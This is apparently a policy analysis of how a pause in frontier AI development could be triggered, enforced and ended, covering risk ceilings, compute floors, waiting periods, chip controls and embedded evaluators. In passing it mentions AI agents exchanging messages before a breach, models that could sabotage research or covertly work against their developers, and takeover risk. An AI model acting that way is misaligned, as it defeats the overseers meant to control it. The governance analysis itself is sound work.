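Tests, incidents and measurements of speed are all stand-ins for what a regulator really wants to limit, which is the chance of a catastrophe. AI Futures Project suggests limiting it directly. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work over a coming period, and no company could exceed, for example, 1% a month. The figure depends on four assumptions, which AI Futures Project offers only as an example:

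- At full speed, it would take 1.5 years to get from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work.
- Going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover.
- Regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.
- There are three frontier companies.

Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of getting through all 54 safely is 0.99 to the power of 54, or 58%. The total risk is 42%, close to the target.

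A monthly ceiling can fail because it doesn't limit the total risk. By the same arithmetic, if regulation extended the 18 months to three years and every company stayed at the 1% limit, the total risk would rise to 66%, not far below the 75% of an unregulated race. Keeping it near 40% would require a ceiling of just under 0.5% a month. Doubling the number of companies has the same effect as doubling the time. Regulators would do better to choose an acceptable total and divide it among the companies and months, although every new entrant would then reduce its rivals' shares.

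Even the original figure is very high. AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But it thinks companies might struggle to get their risk down to 1% because conditions would change so quickly.

A risk ceiling is based on predicted risk, so it could stop a training run before it begins. It also lets a company lower its estimated risk instead of stopping, by withdrawing a misbehaving model or using a safer design. But nobody can check the estimates against results. Getting through 54 company-months without a catastrophe is only a little over twice as likely at a monthly risk of 0.5% as at 2%. Experts also struggle with easier forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

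An authority starting today would do better to rely on failed tests and confirmed incidents, because a sceptical company can examine the evidence itself. Speed-up measurements and risk estimates are still useful for deciding when to test more often and how cautious to be when a test result is unclear.

### How should a pause end?

The simplest way to end a pause is to set its length in advance. The 2023 open letter called for at least six months. With a fixed term, everyone knows the restart date and no official can extend the pause indefinitely, but the date doesn't depend on whether the hazard has been fixed. Suppose a repair is equally likely to take one, three or nine months. A six-month pause would then be five months too long, three months too long, or three months too short.

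A fixed-term pause can also end with nothing learned, because companies have little reason to help investigators if work will restart on the same date regardless. There is plenty to learn from today's models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The order starting a pause should therefore list the questions investigators must answer and let them keep studying existing models.

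A safety standard makes the end of the pause depend on whether the hazard remains. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that the tests for restarting might be harder and more varied than those that started the pause. One reason to do this is that a developer can keep retesting a model until it passes. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, and the results are independent, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three. The developer might also train the model to pass the test it failed without making it any safer. The authority should therefore use new tests and count every attempt.

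If the standard for ending a pause is too high, the pause may never end. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement makes the end of its proposed ban depend partly on broad scientific consensus, which determined dissenters could prevent indefinitely. Some signatories would be happy with this, but a company that agreed to a temporary pause would feel deceived. A pause can also keep researchers from meeting the standard, if the only way to show that a new safety method works is to train the kind of model the pause forbids. Officials may also be tempted to prolong the pause, because the public will blame whoever approved the restart if something goes wrong, but will hardly notice the benefits lost to the delay.

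Competitors would also disagree about who restarts first. Alaga and Schuett expect other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed. If they did, that developer would lose its position, and everyone would have a reason to hide failures. But if everyone had to wait, the developer could hold up its rivals by working slowly. It might be fairer for all of them to resume general training together while the failed model stays quarantined. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face breach. It quarantined the model mainly responsible and let some research resume under new controls, but as of late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind.

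Ending a pause by vote avoids having to define safety in advance, but developers would vote according to what the pause was costing them. If a majority of five companies could end it, three that were short of money could do so with the hazard unresolved. If all five had to agree, one company that benefited from the delay could block a restart. A pause between the United States and China would have only two voters, so any disagreement would be a tie, and the agreement's default outcome would apply.

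Independent assessors could instead vote on whether to renew a pause of fixed length. A pause might last 60 days and then lapse unless they published reasons to continue. They could decide by updating their estimate of the chance that the hazard is real. In the single-test example, that chance is 14% after an alarm. It falls to about 3% if the model then passes a fresh, independent test, and to below 1% after a second pass. If pausing is worthwhile only when the chance is above 2%, the pause should end after the second pass. If dangerous models hide their ability half the time, each pass is less informative, and it takes three passes to bring the chance just below 2%.

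The pause could still be renewed for years if the hazard proved real and nobody could fix it. Stopping for that long may be the right decision, but the downsides would grow, and so would the stock of unused chips that developers could use to advance rapidly after the restart. At every renewal, the assessors should publish what they have learned, including what they tried without success. At OpenAI, one team noticed the agents' messages in late May, but the people who most needed to know did not understand their importance until after the breach.

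## What work would have to stop?

When a pause begins, every company needs to know which of its computers must stop and which of its staff may keep working. Leicht sorts the rules into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into making AI more capable. Safety gates hold back development until it meets a standard, as the restart tests in the previous section would. Speed limits cap progress over a given period. Leicht would combine all three in sequence, and expects that politicians with no prepared plan will choose a blunter measure, such as shutting down a lab or two. Most of the detailed proposals so far are input limits, including one that its supporters call a speed limit.

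### All compute to customers

The AI Futures Project's simplest option would require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, and leave idle any chips that customers didn't need. Training, experiments and internal AI agents would stop, while chatbots and coding tools would keep running on existing models. The project sees this as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets some training resume, and thinks the American government could impose it with almost no preparation.

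Read literally, the rule would also stop useful safety work. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company spends 4% of its compute on software that detects misuse and another 4% on research that adds little to capability. A halt could easily exempt the misuse-detection software, which is part of serving customers safely. AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research too, but expects that exemption to be harder to enforce.

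Losing that research matters because a halt does not make existing models safe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of each gain in capability from the danger that builds up every month a model is in use. A halt prevents only the first. If the models in use carried a 0.1% risk each month, the risk over a six-month halt would be about 0.6%, and researchers would have no compute to reduce it.

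The burden would depend on how much a company already sells. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers, so it would need more than five times as much business to keep all its chips busy. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing, which Gan quotes, that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. But it also warned that some of its infrastructure might be poorly suited to its needs if they changed. A research company with no product would have to stop completely. Meta might mind less than most, since Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving some of its compute from research to inference anyway.

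### Formula One's factory shutdown

Formula One halts development by rival teams every summer. The FIA requires each team to close its factory for 14 consecutive days, normally in August, when there are no races. Teams may not run a wind tunnel, simulate airflow by computer, or design or make parts for the car, and they may not pay a subcontractor to do this work. Marketing, finance, legal and building maintenance staff can keep working. With the FIA's agreement, a team may also repair a car that crashed heavily in the last race before the break.

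The FIA defines prohibited work mostly by machine and department. The wind tunnel must be off, so officials don't have to work out what an engineer hoped to learn from a test.

When the pandemic stopped racing in March 2020, the FIA brought Formula 1's summer shutdown forward and lengthened it to 21 days. In April it extended the shutdown to 35 days and then to 63. Several British teams helped make breathing equipment for hospitals during the shutdown, which was allowed because the work had nothing to do with their cars. The extensions show that an authority can prolong a shared halt at short notice, but the conditions were unusually favourable. No team was missing a race, and all were losing income and had reason to cut costs.

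Teams tell the FIA their shutdown dates in advance. Wind tunnel and airflow simulation use is probably the easiest to check, because the FIA limits both all year and requires teams to report their use. Showing that a designer did no sketching at home is much harder. But engineers often change teams, so a team that broke the rule would have to trust its former employees to keep quiet.

An AI shutdown would also have to focus on machines. AI agents can run experiments while every researcher is on holiday, so sending people home would achieve little unless the research computers stopped too. This would be more complicated than closing a racing team's factory, because an AI company may use the same chips for research and for paying users, while a racing team has no customers who need its wind tunnel in August. Racing teams also know the shutdown date long beforehand and can finish urgent parts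 in July. AI companies would have no such warning if a pause followed a failed test.

### Floors for customers and safety research

AI Futures Project's second option would let some capability research continue. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The government would measure the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust these minimums if capabilities were still advancing too fast.

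The project's model assumes that these floors begin at its Automated Coder milestone and that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capability research effectively gets 10% of compute. If research speed follows the square root of compute, as in Gan's main scenario, a company that had been using 64% of its compute for capability research would slow to about 40% of its former speed.

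According to the project, a fixed share would provide most of its extra time while models were still relatively weak, but that time would be more useful later, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. The government could tighten the floors as models improved, but companies would then have to give up compute just as it became most valuable to them.

The percentage floors preserve the ratio between two companies' research compute if both previously used the same share for research, but they can still hurt the smaller company more. Suppose one company has a million chips and another has 200,000. At 5%, the larger keeps 50,000 for capability research and the smaller keeps 10,000. If a serious training run needs 20,000 chips, only the larger company can still do one. Formula One gives its leading team the smallest allowance of wind tunnel and simulation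 time so that others can catch up, but a leading AI company would probably refuse such a rule.

Extra compute for safety research can come from serving customers instead of from capability research. Gan models a company that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and borrows AI Futures Project's example of 18 months at full speed with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51% without slowing capabilities. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. These figures come from a scenario based on judgements of risk and are not forecasts.

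Which work should give up compute depends on what customers would gain when capability research was finished. If they could immediately use the compute it freed, delaying the research would hurt them more than giving up some service now. If they could not, capability research should give up compute as well. When research already uses more than about 64% of compute, taking it from capability research hurts customers less, even if they could use everything the finished research freed. Gan reports that, according to its 2026 accounts, one frontier company devoted at least 73% of its compute spending to work other than serving paying customers. Some of that was presumably for safety and other internal work, so the figure only roughly supports taking the compute from capability research.

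### Limiting which models may do the research

AI Futures Project's third option would restrict research tools instead of compute. Companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train and sell new models and employ as many human researchers as they liked. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it for their work. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

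How much this slows research depends on how much better each model is than the last. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, and consider two cases, one in which each new model makes research 20% faster and one in which it doubles the speed. If the schedule stays fixed, a waiting period would slow research by these amounts compared with using every model at once:

| Wait before a model may assist research | Each model adds 20% | Each model doubles the speed |
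|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 8% |
| 60 days | 11% | 33% |
| 90 days | 17% | 50% |
| Nine months | 42% | 88% |

The rule therefore slows progress only slightly if AI is barely speeding up research, but a great deal if AI is greatly speeding up research. AI Futures Project thinks this could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that rapid self-improvement is coming. In its modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the compute floors at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

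The same waiting period would affect rivals differently. A company with many human researchers would lose less than a small one that relied on agents. If each company used only its own models, the leader would still have better tools than a follower. But if the follower could buy access to the leader's models once they were nine months old, both would have the same tools. AI Futures Project also mentions a version that bans models above a set capability level from doing research, which would restrict the leader first.

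Whether to limit models or compute depends partly on what is speeding up research. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to:

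labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, removing it would cut progress to 47% of its former speed under this formula. Reducing research compute from 64% of the company's total to 15% would cut progress to 52% of its former speed if labour stayed the same. In practice, a compute cap would slow progress further because internal AI agents also need compute.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later. Neither removes the need to inspect computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break almost any limit on research, including a waiting period, on chips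 that nobody was monitoring. A rule that never mentions compute may still need a full account of where the compute went.

### Amodei's speed limit and Anthropic's first steps

In November, Amodei proposed legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At the harmless end, AI companies use models to make their chips' calculations more efficient, as they have for years. At the other end, each model would build its successor without human understanding or intervention. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

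Under Leicht's definitions, this is closer to an input limit than a speed limit. It withholds a tool from researchers but doesn't limit how much progress they may make without it, even if one of them has an exceptionally good idea during the waiting period. The legislation would also have to define "significantly", because a company could release many small improvements that each fell below the threshold.

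Lifland's estimates assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use AI Futures Project's latest model and find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months. The delay can be longer than a single wait because every new generation of AI has to wait too. It is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

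Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to improve future models' capabilities. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.

AI Futures Project's models give these estimates, all medians except the one for the compute cap:

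| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability compute from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | Rapid AI-driven acceleration | About a year |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
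| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week pretraining delay (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

These estimates come from closely related models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses the wide uncertainty around the medians. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment.

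Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, perhaps slightly more, even though it sounds like the larger sacrifice. The company stopped one training run but continued its research. Researchers can spend those weeks improving methods and data, so the run that starts in January may be better than one started in November would have been. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to improve security, a benefit that a capabilities forecast doesn't measure.

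Critics say the 14-day wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days of delay, and only if all research stopped during each one.

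That is a fair objection to the 14 days as a safety measure. The wait looks better as a practice run, which is partly why Lifland welcomes it. Anthropic's staff will have to decide case by case what counts as using a new model for capability research, and a future law could borrow their answers. The company is also acting alone, so it would lose more ground to its rivals if it waited longer. Investors did not seem to mind the wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's share price is weak evidence of how much the wait will hurt the company.

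A waiting period that only one company adopts could directly help its rivals. elifland and romeo distinguish rules that restrict only a company's internal use of a model from rules that apply equally to outsiders. Under the first kind of rule, if Anthropic sold a new model during the 14 days, a competitor might be able to use it for AI research while Anthropic's own researchers could not. A shared rule would have to cover every developer's use of every new model, including models bought from someone else.

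### Short delays every quarter

A milder rule that delayed major releases by one or two weeks each quarter would hardly slow capabilities. Suppose every developer finishes a model at the start of each quarter and has to hold it back for two weeks. Customers get each model two weeks late, but work on the next one continues in the meantime, so the delay is still only two weeks after a year.

Stopping capability research for two weeks a quarter would have much more effect, because the lost time adds up. Working 11 weeks out of 13 at a constant rate, researchers would need about 14 months to make a year's progress, compared with about 13 months if they stopped for one week a quarter. Everyone would know the dates in advance, as in Formula One, and each halt would give inspectors another chance to find what they missed in the last one.

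A release delay would most hurt a company whose new model was ready just as the delay began, especially if its rival had released one the week before. A shared research halt would be fairer in that respect. But it would stop both large training runs and minor experiments, and the large runs might take longer to restart.

### Safety research or capability research?

Nearly all these rules have to separate work that makes AI safer from work that makes it more capable, and much research does both. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it a better product. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could help both auditors and teams trying to make the model more capable.

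Larsen and Dean count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they cannot define this precisely, but they consider the exact line less important than ensuring that no exempt work has large effects on capabilities. A company would publish its compute use, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 exempt projects. An algorithm or auditor would choose these projects at random, with a higher chance of selection for those that used more compute.

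In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count too much work as capability research than too little. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety. They also want outsiders to have access to models, so that power and knowledge don't stay inside a few companies. They would not put much effort into classifying work that needs very little compute. That makes a compute limit easier to run, though a small experiment can occasionally lead to an important discovery.

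Counting mixed work as capability research could discourage the kind of safety research that companies are most willing to fund. Suppose a company may spend 15% of its compute on capabilities, and a promising safety project that also improves its models needs 5%. The project would use up a third of the allowance, so managers might instead choose a project that improved the models more.

To avoid having to classify research as safety or capabilities work, AI Futures Project would make companies publish what they do with the compute set aside for safety. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. By default, companies would publish all results and code from this compute, except code that auditors had agreed to keep private, such as code that revealed a model's design. Researchers could appeal to the auditors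 to withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any advance in capabilities became public. Companies could also meet the safety compute requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

This changes the incentives but also affects relative positions. If a leader publishes something useful, a follower can use it without doing the research and may close part of the gap. A leader could respond by keeping its best algorithms out of its safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to its real models. AI Futures Project recognises the second problem and suggests starting with a floor of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. The government would raise it towards 25% only once the published work seemed to be improving safety without advancing capabilities too much.

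Waiting periods raise the same problem. AI Futures Project would ideally let new models help with testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exemptions if companies exploited them. Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so it depends on the researchers' purpose, whereas Larsen and Dean look at the effect of the work. Anthropic's wording would allow a new model to spend its first two weeks on a safety project that happened to make the next model much more capable. An outside inspector can sometimes measure such an effect, but it is much harder to prove what the researchers intended.

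Westover and Sheffield suggest removing the exemption for narrow safety work if officials cannot agree on which projects are really about safety. Removing it would make the rule much easier to enforce, but safety researchers would have to compete with capability researchers for the same small share of compute.

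## How could a competitor gain from the pause, and how could that be prevented?

A company could come out of a pause ahead of its rivals by breaking the rules, but also by preparing well. Racing teams plan for caution periods in advance, and AI companies would have longer to plan and far more money at stake.

### Before the pause

An AI company that expected a pause would want to get as much done as possible before it took effect, just as NASCAR drivers used to race back to the line after a caution flag came out.

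A competitor would gain little just by moving compute into research. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. If it cut off every customer for three months and gave their share to research, its research compute would rise by 30%. If research speed follows the square root of compute, the company would gain about 13 days of progress and lose three months of revenue. It would do better to skip safety tests and rush a large training run to completion before the pause, because it could probably sell a finished model during the pause but not an unfinished one. The prospect of a pause could therefore make the weeks before it more dangerous.

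A retrospective trigger would reduce the incentive to rush to finish training before a pause. For example, the rules could freeze any model whose training ended in the 60 days before the pause. Legislators would have to pass such a rule well in advance, or companies could fairly complain that the authority was punishing work that was legal when they did it. The cutoff would also be arbitrary, since a company that finished 61 days before the pause could sell its model and a rival that finished two days later could not. Companies that can see a pause coming will also rush earlier, and a pause triggered by a speed-up that evaluators measure every few months is easier to anticipate than one triggered by an accident.

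A company might also trigger a pause when it would benefit from one. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a test, its rivals also stop similar work, which would help a developer whose new chips were late. Outside assessors could guard against invented results by trying to reproduce the failure before rivals lost much time. But a failure can be both real and deliberate, as Piquet's crash was when Renault ordered it at Singapore. If a company trained a model to break into networks in order to trigger a pause, the hazard would be real, and reproducing the failure would not show whether it was deliberate. Investigators would need training records or a witness to establish that.

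Making the reporting company restart last would remove its gain from a false report, but it would also punish companies for honest reports. One compromise is to let a company restart with everyone else if it promptly reports its own failure, and to make it wait longer if outsiders find the failure first.

### During the pause

The most direct way to cheat is to keep training in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would make this harder by controlling where AI chips are kept. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

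If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second continuously, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one. A cheater who wanted to train faster would have to link many hidden clusters, which would give inspectors more to find. The main weakness of the thresholds is that algorithms keep improving, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well. Their thresholds suit a ban that might last decades, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as many operations as the higher one. A short pause at the frontier could allow much larger runs.

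A company could also use the pause to produce training data. Developers now train models partly on records of AI attempts at practice tasks, and a company could generate and grade these attempts during the pause, then train on them once it ends. AI Futures Project lists this among the biggest weaknesses of its proposal to reserve all compute for customers. A company could appear to comply while a friendly firm bought access as a customer, generated the data and sold it back.

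Under the project's proposal, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders, and not to train on customers' data or any other data they retain from serving customers. The ban on using data from the pause would have to continue after the restart, or companies would save the data and train on it then. But it is hard to tell from a piece of data when it was made. An auditor could record a digital fingerprint of each company's training data on the first day of the pause and look for unexplained additions later. Even then, a company might say, sometimes truthfully, that it had generated the new data after the restart.

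Efficiency improvements are harder to forbid because making existing models cheaper to run benefits customers. But a company that halves the cost can run twice as many AI research agents on the same chips after the restart. Companies could also gain an advantage by labelling capability research as safety research, much as changes allowed for reliability could improve performance during Formula One's engine freeze.

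The main proposed remedy is compulsory publication. AI Futures Project would extend this well beyond safety research under an international agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes "total research transparency", under which data centres that train frontier models would publish their model designs and training methods, while data centres that serve customers would stay private.

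Publication helps followers catch up, and researchers can still keep ideas to themselves until the restart. Some published ideas might also be dangerous. In the project's plan, an international consortium decides which new algorithms companies may use, so a country that broke the agreement could immediately use all the forbidden ones.

A rich company could use a pause to hire its rivals' researchers, especially from companies that were short of money. The recruits would know which of their former employers' experiments had been going well. The authority could bar recruits from capability research for six months after the restart, which would make hiring them less useful without stopping anyone from changing jobs. But a rich company could afford to pay people to wait, and the rule would keep some researchers from work they wanted to do because of a pause they had not caused.

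Buying chips may be the most valuable legal preparation. In the earlier example, a leader at 24 points and a follower at 18 each gain one point a month. If the follower doubles its research chips during a six-month halt and the leader buys none, the follower will restart at about 1.4 points a month and catch up 14.5 months later.

### After the restart

Chips would weaken the pause even if every company bought them at the same rate. Suppose each developer's research compute doubles every six months, and research speed again follows the square root of compute. If chips keep arriving during a six-month halt, each developer restarts about 40% faster than it stopped. The halt's effect then shrinks over time:

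| Capability level | Delay if chips keep arriving | Delay if chip stocks are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer would have reached one year after the halt began | 3.3 months | 6 months |
| What it would have reached after two years | 1.7 months | 6 months |

A limit on chip purchases could preserve much of the time that a pause is meant to gain. But chip makers would keep producing chips. They might sell them to companies outside the pause, or stockpile them and deliver them all on the day of the restart, so the limit would also have to spread out deliveries after the pause.

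Somebody also has to decide who gets the new chips. *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* summarises a plan in which governments would auction permits for scarce automation capacity. An auction favours the company with the most money. Allocating permits in proportion to the chips each company held when the pause began would preserve relative positions better, though followers would object for the same reasons they object to any freeze.

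The authority could also restart research in stages. For example, every company might use 25% of its normal research compute in the first month, 50% in the second and 75% in the third. By the square-root rule, this would set each company back about four weeks and give inspectors three months to watch for trouble. But a large company might be able to do a serious training run with a quarter of its compute when a small company could not. A staged restart also would not stop a company that decided to quit cooperating and use all its compute.

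The last problem becomes severe if the pause lasts for years. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under its "Plan A", the world restrains software progress from about 2030 while the number of chips continues to grow. The project calls the unused potential "dry tinder".

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how much faster an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement, would be if the deal collapsed. In its calculation, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster after a collapse in 2033 than at the start of the deal, and about 600 times faster after a collapse in 2040. If it would have taken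 a year at the start, it might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Fear of being second would also make each side more likely to break the deal.

The project's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put nearly all its data centres within its rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would work only while the rival kept sending encrypted messages. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

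Forethought has three doubts about this. A country might take days to detect cheating, and by then the cheat could have copied its new model elsewhere. The cheat might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its data centres. Above all, the victim might decide not to act. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back from striking because its enemy would strike in return. Here, the same fear would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat, because the victim would lose its own data centres too. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which might by then make up most of the physical economy.

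China would have a further reason to hesitate before striking, because each side would keep a protected reserve of chips in proportion to what it had before the deal. By 2040, China would have about half as much compute as the United States in total, but only a tenth as much in reserve. It could therefore punish American cheating only by becoming much weaker relative to the United States. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry, and few governments would accept that risk.

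Forethought tentatively prefers freezing the construction of chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Governments could lift a freeze later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. But larger models that reason in readable language may be safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read, and stolen software is easier to hide than stolen hardware. For a pause of a few months between companies, a limit on chip deliveries should be enough, without the need to put a data centre in Mongolia.

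### Embedded evaluators

Most of these rules require someone to see what happens inside the companies. Amodei takes the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. Testing a finished model shows much less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that risk also depends on a company's procedures and controls.

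Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no power that Anthropic cannot revoke, and social ties that would disqualify an accountant from an audit. METR acknowledges some of these ties and works in a shared research centre that also hosts employees of AI labs. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, which matters most in a pause, when the company has the strongest reason to remove an evaluator.

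Anthropic has made the most progress. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. METR is allowed to say whether Anthropic has removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on what was removed. For its November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can judge how much they are missing.

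Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluators may still want to keep the contract.

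OpenAI has moved more cautiously. In September, Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its six-person team gets four months inside the company, with access limited to agreed subjects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

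Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. This restriction on publishing employees' accounts would be a serious handicap in a pause, because such an account might be the first sign of secret work.

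In the OpenAI pilots, METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers. Neither job involves checking whether OpenAI has stopped training. An inspector enforcing a pause would need access to purchase records, lists of computing jobs and data stores for as long as the pause lasted. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a law requiring every frontier company to give evaluators roughly employee-like access. Such a law would solve the problem of revocable access if it also stopped companies from dismissing an evaluator.

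A small team can check a large company by sampling. Suppose 1% of the jobs running on the company's computers are forbidden and evaluators inspect 200 jobs at random. They have an 87% chance of picking at least one forbidden job. If they recognise only half of the forbidden jobs they see, their chance of catching the company falls to 63%. They should check large jobs more often, since a company could put all its forbidden work into one. Sampling can't catch a job that the company leaves off the list it gives evaluators.

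### Witnesses, chips and cables

Employees may notice what is missing from the list. AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce a domestic limit on compute if the government imposed harsh penalties. Interviews could begin almost immediately. Employees would need a way to report to someone outside the company, which Renault's whistleblowing policy did not provide.

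Automation makes whistleblowing a weaker check. If a secret project involves 50 people and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 10%. Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine might encourage more of them to come forward, but it wouldn't increase the number of people who know about the project.

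Compute accounting depends less on witnesses. Inspectors compare the chips a company has bought with the chips they can find, then compare the computing time available with the jobs the company has declared. If a company bought 100,000 chips and its declared data centres contain 92,000, it has to explain the other 8,000. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine such tracing with technical and legal limits on access to computing power. Electricity records can reveal an undeclared data centre, but they are less useful for showing what its chips are doing, since serving customers also uses a lot of power.

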